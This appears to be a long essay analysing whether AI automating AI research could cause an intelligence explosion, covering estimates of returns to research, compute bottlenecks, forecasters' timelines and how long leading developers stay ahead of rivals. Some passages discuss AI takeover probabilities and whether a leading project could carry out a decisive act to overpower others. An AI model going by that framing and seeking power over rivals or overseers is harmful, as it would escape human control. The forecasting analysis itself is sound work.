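METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This could be a single step up or the start of a much longer acceleration, depending on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and more research makes better AI. If each round takes less time than the one before, years of progress could happen within months, which writers on AI call an intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, the progress comes only from better algorithms and training methods, while the developer's stock of chips stays the same.

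### Why the result depends on one number

Suppose AI does all of a developer's research, and let software ability mean the amount of AI work the developer gets out of its chips. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But easy discoveries tend to come first, so each doubling of software ability takes more research than the last. The number r measures how quickly discoveries get harder. It is the number of times software ability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles:

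software ability ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

To double software ability, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling then starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. The AI, however, now does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

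| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time to the model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 148 months | none |
| 1 | 100% | 60 months | none |
| 1.2 | 89% | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 71% | 20 months | 20 months |

With r at 0.8, progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all the research. With r above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. When r is 1.2, that time is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months.

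This kind of acceleration need not be sudden. With r at 1.2, software ability doubles 2.1 times in the first year, 2.8 times in the second, 4.2 times in the third and 8.6 times in the fourth. Progress speeds up by a third from the first year to the second, which is easy to dismiss as noise. With r at 2, ability doubles 2.5 times in the first year, and all the remaining doublings come in the next eight and a half months. Both curves are smooth and would count as continuous takeoffs, but institutions would have far less time with the second.

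Nothing becomes infinitely capable, so the formula must fail before the limit, and probably well before it. When r is 2, the formula implies that the tenth doubling takes about eight days, while the largest training runs take months. A developer can't benefit fully from a better training method until it has trained a model with it, though more efficient methods also shorten training. The value of r should also fall as algorithms approach the best possible efficiency. If r started at 1.2 and dropped below 1 after six doublings, the developer would have gained a factor of 64 in a little over two years, and progress would then slow.

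Nobody knows how far AI efficiency can improve before it reaches a ceiling. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, one of the researchers interviewed people and asked them to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In the comments, this researcher agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than the study's simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make dramatic explosions more likely. It would presumably also make it more likely that progress fizzles out early.

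The formula also assumes that people no longer do any of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that r combines. More efficient AI does more of the work it can already do, while more capable AI takes over work that only people could do before. The difference matters because research tasks depend on each other. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI a developer runs. Halving the human share raises that limit to twenty times. An AI that becomes more efficient without getting better at judging research would soon reach the limit.

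### Estimates of r

Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, built an influential early model of the loop in 2023. This compute-centred model treated AI ability as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and let AI take over more tasks as that product grew. Davidson put r for software a little above 1. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Forethought's later simulations used a similar central value for r, about 1.2, with a range that included values well below 1.

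Newer estimates are somewhat higher. A review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cites central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The review concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but notes that the data are limited and the models highly simplified. It also says that productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

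Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this can overestimate r because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a very large one. If training runs grew after researchers discovered the method, part of the measured gain came from extra chips, which would not be available in a software intelligence explosion.

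Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He illustrates the correction with a company that trains a model using 10^25 operations in 2025 and another using three times as many in 2026. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient, but at the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

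This difference is larger than it looks because r depends on growth rates, and going from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a quarter (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 0.76). The same cut would turn Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 into roughly 0.9 to 1.4, which spans the threshold. Davidson's numbers are made up, so they don't show the true size of the bias, but even a modest bias could change whether the estimates imply that progress accelerates. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at a fixed scale. They could probably do so easily, and it would be more informative than more modelling.

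Software is also only one of the feedback loops. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, adds AI that designs better chips and AI that builds more of them. These loops could continue after software gains ran out, but they involve factories, and manufacturing can't be sped up arbitrarily, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), combines technological and economic feedback. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. That is fast for an economy but gives governments much more time than most of the scenarios that worry Yudkowsky.

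### Whether computing power would hold research back

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. If a developer had a million brilliant AI researchers but the same data centres as before, most of them might have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which here measures how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If labour and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, the speed of research is

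(½ × L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

and L is the factor by which labour has grown. At an elasticity of 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula, which gives the square root of L.

| Elasticity | Research speed with 4 times the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
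| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The rows are nearly the same in the first column but differ widely in the last, so a developer could get large early gains from AI labour and still reach a hard limit later.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. Their second model accounted for the extra computing power that experiments near the frontier need as the best models grow. In that model, the two were complements, with an elasticity below 1. The result therefore depends on what counts as an experiment. The largest models might stop growing during a software explosion, so frontier experiments might stop needing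 more computing power. That somewhat weakens the second model's case against an explosion, but it doesn't remove the limit.

Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method trains a model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that size. The limit in the table's last column then rises along with software ability. How far this helps depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models, which they can't do for the scale-dependent methods that Davidson describes.

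*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that computing power can run short in several ways, because developers use it to run experiments, to run the AI systems that do the research and to train the final model. Relieving one shortage may do little for the others. Tasks that AI can't do, or a lack of data, could also delay self-improvement.

Anthropic's recent disclosures mainly concern training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that progress could keep accelerating as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs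 don't get much larger.

This is only weak evidence that research could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, because a company can spend little on training each model after spending far more on the experiments that showed how to do it. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

If algorithms matter this much, the no-alternative premise gains some support. Several proposed international agreements would slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that such agreements look less workable if frontier models need less computing power than people thought. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long. A third user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities turn out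 to need.

### Davidson's update, stage by stage

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), published a week after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson calls the evidence a strong reason to expect AI to fully automate AI research sooner. He considers it only a moderate reason to expect that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. Many readers had treated these two conclusions as one.

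Davidson divides the feedback loop into stages. In the first, more capable AI provides more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, recently produced a large rise in useful labour.

A shortage of computing power would weaken the next link, from labour to total research effort. Davidson argues that extra labour alone has already roughly doubled the speed of research, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. It doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to matter later, which he always found more plausible.

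The table above supports him. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI has multiplied their output by about 12, and Cotra estimates that the company's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. An elasticity of 0.5 fits that estimate poorly because it can't produce more than a doubling. With 12 times the labour, an elasticity of 0.7 gives a speed-up of 2.5, and an elasticity of 1 gives 3.5. Both are close enough to Cotra's range, given how uncertain these figures are. But an elasticity of 0.7 implies that research on fixed chips could never go more than five times as fast, while an elasticity of 1 implies no limit.

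The last link runs from research effort to more capable AI. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more effort. Davidson takes this as slight evidence that effort produces more progress than he had thought. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of this link's strength by more, since something must have caused it. That reasoning holds for past progress, but a discovery like reinforcement learning may be a lucky find that researchers can't count on repeating, in which case it is little evidence about future returns to effort.

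Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". He also argues that there could be serious trouble without one, because automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast even if progress never accelerated further, and he doesn't think the world could handle that.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed predictions about AI improving AI. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

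Individual predictions differed widely from the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress on coding time horizons was 104% as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but 66% as fast as on the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

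At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in computing power and staff would push it back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives August forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder, defined as AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Although the three forecasters used the same model and largely the same evidence, Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

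Their favourite simple method shows why forecasters who agree on the method can disagree about the date. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a programmer's speed, and the method assumes that the added part, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The added part therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the current uplift was 1.2, the upper end of METR's trial results, the added part would have to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date would be about a year later. At 1.04, the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, it would be almost two years later.

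Less than three months later, METR's assessment contradicted these forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the assessment implied AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. AI could still be behind the scenario on other measures, because the scenario assumed that the same speed-up would require more capable models. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

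All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They call AI researchers superhuman if a company would choose them alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

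The November revision uses several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
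| Davidson's simple model, if there is a software explosion | 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, on METR's reading of that data, or on what Anthropic's employees say about themselves. An error in METR's estimate would shift the dates in several rows.

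I would be wary of the last row in particular. — 

The group's model had given METR's result less than a 4% chance, so keeping only the runs that match it means forecasting from a small set of extreme runs. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because of an error, those runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a more modest speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

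Small errors in those two speed-ups greatly change the extrapolated pace of progress. If AI's contribution grew from 0.2 times the old pace in May to 0.7 times in November, it grew 3.5-fold in six months. Two more six-month periods of the same growth would make progress almost ten times as fast as the old pace by November 2027. If the true figures were 0.3 and 0.5, the same extrapolation gives 2.4 times the old pace. METR's uncertainty is wide enough to allow either pair.

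### Christiano's view and the sceptics

Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2021, now warns of a very fast one. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a one in three chance that the current path leads to superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of AI taking over in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

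His new forecast is consistent with his belief in continuity, since a smooth curve can be steep. But it fits poorly with the economic test he proposed in 2018, because world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast by his definition. Yudkowsky's prediction that the economy would look fairly ordinary until late in the process would then have been more accurate.

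But Christiano's practical conclusion differs from Yudkowsky's. He wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion and slowing down would be too risky for anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. A pause by several laboratories is part of a pivotal process, and Christiano wants it before the decisive period rather than during it.

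Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of the evidence but doubts that an intelligence explosion will follow. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that a fixed pool of chips and data would support a feedback loop running through many orders of magnitude in the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that even a 20% chance would require a serious plan.

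Other sceptics ask whether AI can learn to do research that has no clear score. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied that AI research already has good measures, such as loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argued that methods developed for mathematics problems work in many other fields.

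His reply is convincing for pretraining but less convincing for the rest. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and models are still worse at judging which research is worth doing than at improving a given score. Patel's argument about data is stronger. He and the student Jerry Han compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the pretraining progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If so, AI could automate much of that work too.

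Mowshowitz takes a position between the two camps. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people now treat superintelligence that year as expected when it is only possible. He also thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own progress.

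### Forecasts, observations and the speed premise

Observations support only the first part of the loop. AI already speeds up research at one leading company, probably enough to make a clear difference to its overall pace, although METR could publish less than half of the evidence it found most informative. No developer has fully automated its research, and nobody has seen progress accelerate while computing power stayed fixed, because computing power grew throughout the period that the estimates of r cover.

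Lifland, Kokotajlo, Davidson and Mowshowitz all shortened their timelines in response to the same assessment of one company, so their forecasts are mostly several interpretations of one piece of evidence. Their disagreements are more informative. They agree fairly closely on what AI can do now but disagree about r, the elasticity and how far software is from its limits, none of which anyone has measured well.

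The speed premise has still become more likely, and it can be true without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and come into force. At the old pace, AI would make two years of progress in that time. At two to three times that pace, which is Davidson's estimate, it would make four to six years of progress, and at almost ten times, close to twenty. A legislature might keep up with the first of these by writing rules that tighten automatically as models improve. With the last, it would probably be regulating systems that were no longer in use.

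The stronger claim, that institutions will have only months between manageable AI and overwhelming AI, is still a forecast. It requires r to stay well above 1 for many doublings, with no shortage of chips. The most useful early sign would be accelerating improvement in a developer's algorithms while its computing power for experiments did not grow, but only the developers have the data to show this.

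## How far the leading developer is ahead of the others

Faster progress helps a project carry out a decisive act only if the project is ahead of its rivals. Its lead in months is the time the closest rival needs to catch up, which limits how long the project has to act. Its lead in capability is how much better its AI is today than the closest rival's, which affects whether it could overpower anyone.

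If time horizons double every d months, a lead of m months makes the leader's horizon 2^(m ÷ d) times as long as its rival's. When horizons doubled every seven months, as on METR's original chart, a three-month lead made the leader's horizon 1.35 times as long. Now that they double about every 3.6 months, the same lead makes it 1.78 times as long. The last column of the table shows the ratio if the pace doubles once more.

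| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.78 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |

As progress speeds up, a rival that stays seven months behind the leader falls further behind in capability, even without slowing down.

A factor of 1.78 is still a modest advantage. Given the slope in METR's data for Claude Opus 4.6, the leader would succeed at 59% of the tasks on which its rival succeeds half the time. A full year's lead would raise that to 80%. Neither lead looks large enough to defeat every other project, unless the leader has also crossed the kind of threshold Yudkowsky expects.

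### How long leading models stayed unmatched

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and other companies took about a year to match it. No later model has led for nearly as long. The table lists some of the models that have held the record on the ECI, with scores mostly from Epoch AI, and how long it took another company's model to score at least as high.

| Record holder | Release | ECI | First rival to match it | Time unmatched |
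|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.3 | Grok 4 (147.4) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (153.7) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 2 weeks |
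| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (about level) | 8 days |

These times are rough, because the error range on a typical score is about ten points wide and some models score within a point of each other. They also partly reflect release schedules. If two companies improved at the same pace, each released a model every four months, and their releases alternated evenly, each would hold the record for two months at a time although neither was ahead. If they improved at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates, each release would beat the old record by 2.3 points. The rivals that ended the three runs between November 2025 and March 2026 beat the old record by about one point or less, so those changes of leader are what we would expect if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were level.

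### The leaders in November 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the record-setting model on November 9. Its score was five points above the previous high, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) noted that it matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI and was three points behind on a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came next on the rival index with 60 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

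Which company leads depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The same month, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind Fable 5.1. Epoch has since raised GPT-6 Astra's ECI score to 169, a change larger than its original two-point lead.

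*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the November models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. A project planning a decisive act would need to lead in several of these fields at once, and no company clearly does.

Meta and xAI were further back. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points, against 65 for Fable 5.2, although it had not scored the stronger Full version of Muse Wonder. Meta does better at programming, and in September its Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

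xAI's founder, Elon Musk, said in November that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported. Opus 5.5 was released in September, so even if Musk is right, xAI will have taken four or five months to catch up with a model that is no longer Anthropic's best. In July 2025, Grok 4 matched o3 only 12 weeks after o3's release.

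### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so how far these models lag behind closed ones determines how soon a capability reaches people whom no laboratory supervises. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, behind the best closed ones. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or eight points.

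The method used to measure the lag in months favors the open models. Epoch re-estimates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of those runs. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six. The eight-point gap implies a similar lag, about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch also thinks its estimates may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

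Other measurements fall in the same range. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI safety institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists studies that include an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber and one of about seven months for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. The gap has probably not changed much since 2025. An increase from seven points to eight is within Epoch's margin of error, and the other estimates use methods too different to show a trend.

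A developer can be only a few months behind and still have a much weaker model if the leader has just released a better one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that in June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Both scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. A defender with Fable 5 therefore had a considerably better model than an attacker with GLM-5.2, who had roughly what OpenAI's customers had in the spring.

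Most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that American models held the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap was near its shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model passed the score OpenAI's o1-mini had set four months earlier.

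The highest-placed Chinese model in 2026 may have been Kimi K3, which the start-up Moonshot announced in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, however, and developers publish ones that suit their models. Kimi K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind both of those models, is impressive, but the ranking dates from the day after the announcement.

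Followers also seem to need far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, a figure it labels speculative. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 1/86 as many operations. Even if the Grok estimate is several times too high, Moonshot reached a level that had been near the frontier the previous summer despite a shortage of training chips.

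### What public scores leave out

A developer's lead depends on its best model, whether or not it has released that model. Suppose two companies' public models are equally capable, but one company releases each model as soon as it is ready and the other tests each model for three months first. The company that tests first is three months ahead, and at the current pace of progress its best model has a time horizon 1.78 times as long as its rival's.

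Both Anthropic and OpenAI have newer models that they have not released, and nobody outside the companies has compared them. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. The report appeared two days before Fable 5.2 came out, so the model may have been Fable 5.2, in which case the proof would not be evidence of a large hidden lead.

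Companies with equal models can also differ in how much computing power they use for their own research. A company with three times as many chips for research as its rival can run three times as many AI researchers and experiments. Its next model should come sooner, though probably not three times as soon, because discoveries get harder and some of the work would overlap. Neither the ECI nor any other public score would show this advantage until the next model arrived. The amount of computing power each company uses for research may be the most important missing figure for the lead premise, since it would indicate whether today's tie is likely to last.

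### What shrinks a lead

Theft can shrink a lead faster than anything else. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model at once if it has enough chips. A rival that steals only the training recipe has to train its own model, which may take three to four months. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. On that view, an apparent lead of seven months could be only three or four.

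Rivals can also copy the leader by legal or partly legal means. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether distillation and hiring could let Chinese and open-model companies compete with the leaders. Distillation can't begin until the stronger model is available in some form, so a laboratory could prevent it by keeping the model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Secrecy is less effective against hiring. An employee who changes companies can save the new employer months of experiments without taking any files, just by knowing which of a hundred ideas worked.

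A rival sometimes makes, or seems to make, the same discovery independently. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 of its AI agents took 88 hours to find a case in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid to infinite speed. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had adopted the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work and said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

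On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which they produced with heavy help from AI. Their result is stronger because the fluid breaks down without any outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained that month.

The dispute matters little for the lead premise, because on either account the first group to find a good approach had almost no lead. On OpenAI's account, two groups working with different companies' AI were pursuing the same breakthrough at the same time, while on Buckmaster's, news of a promising method was enough for a competitor to finish first within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also both found weaknesses in cryptography that autumn, which suggests that the Navier–Stokes case was not a fluke. Still, a proof is easier to copy than a model. Once someone has the right idea, a few days of computing may be enough to finish the proof, whereas a frontier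 model takes months to train and depends on many smaller discoveries.

### What widens a lead

Research automation could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when AI doubles A's pace, and B's pace stays the same. A year later, A has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and B has made 12, so A's lead has grown from three months to 15. B would need 15 months to reach A's current level, but a lag of the kind Epoch measures would be only 7.5 months, because A was at B's current level 7.5 months ago. If only the leader is speeding up, published lags therefore understate how long its rivals would need to reach its current level.

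So far the leader does not seem to be speeding up alone. METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which should have opened a clear gap if its rivals had kept to their old pace, but OpenAI matched Anthropic's ECI score within days of Fable 5.2's release. Part of Anthropic's faster progress was also catching up with the industry's best score. One reason the race has stayed even may be that Anthropic and OpenAI sell their best coding agents, so anyone can buy much of the tool that is supposed to produce the lead.

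A laboratory could stop selling its best AI systems for research and use them only internally. It would give up revenue, but it would keep the entire research speedup for itself, and its competitors would lose the chance to distil the systems. Companies already withhold information for similar reasons, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. If a gap opens among the top laboratories, withheld models are a likely cause, and the gap would be slow to appear in public scores.

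Chip controls mostly affect the gap between American and Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had avoided importing Nvidia chips by using them in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, say the rule closes a loophole and the next step is up to Congress and the president.

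The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely. When a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is on average three months old; with one release a year, the average is six months. Even if Moonshot's models stayed equally good on the day of release, the company would fall a further three months behind on average, and a further six months just before each new release. It would fall further behind if having fewer chips also made its models worse.

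Moonshot's estimate may be self-interested, since it is an argument against the rule. It also describes a complete loss of access, which licences and smuggling may prevent. But even if most recent progress has come from algorithms, as Kaplan says, finding them takes experiments, so the rule might affect Chinese research more than Kimi K2.5's cheap training run suggests.

### Two gaps and the lead premise

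The public record for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google counts against the premise that the leading developer would have enough time to act before the others caught up. GPT-4 led for a year, but recent leads have lasted a few months at most, and often only weeks. Yudkowsky's shortest estimate of the time available was six months. Three months would be too short for many physical plans, since electronic parts alone can take that long to arrive. A company could have a hidden lead of several months, but there is no good evidence of one, and the company could not be sure of its lead without knowing what its competitors had developed but not released.

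The top laboratories' lead over everyone else is longer and more stable. They are around half a year ahead of the best open-weight and Chinese models, which is roughly the low end of Yudkowsky's range. The lead may be longer if unreleased systems are counted, and chip controls could widen it. But two or three companies share this lead, so a company that acted alone would face its strongest opposition from competitors with almost the same AI. The lead is more useful to companies that act together, for example by pausing in the way Christiano proposes, and three companies can agree more easily than thirty. They would not have long to act, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

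An intelligence explosion could make the lead premise true again. In the earlier example, a feedback loop with r at 2 reaches its limit after about 20 months. If two companies follow this path three months apart, the leader's software is 1.3 times as capable as its rival's at the start, four times as capable when the leader is three months from the limit, and 16 times as capable when it is one month away. The real advantage would be smaller, because the formula fails before the limit, but a lead too short to matter in 2026 might still be decisive for a few weeks at the end.

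## Controlled tests of AI hacking and flaw finding

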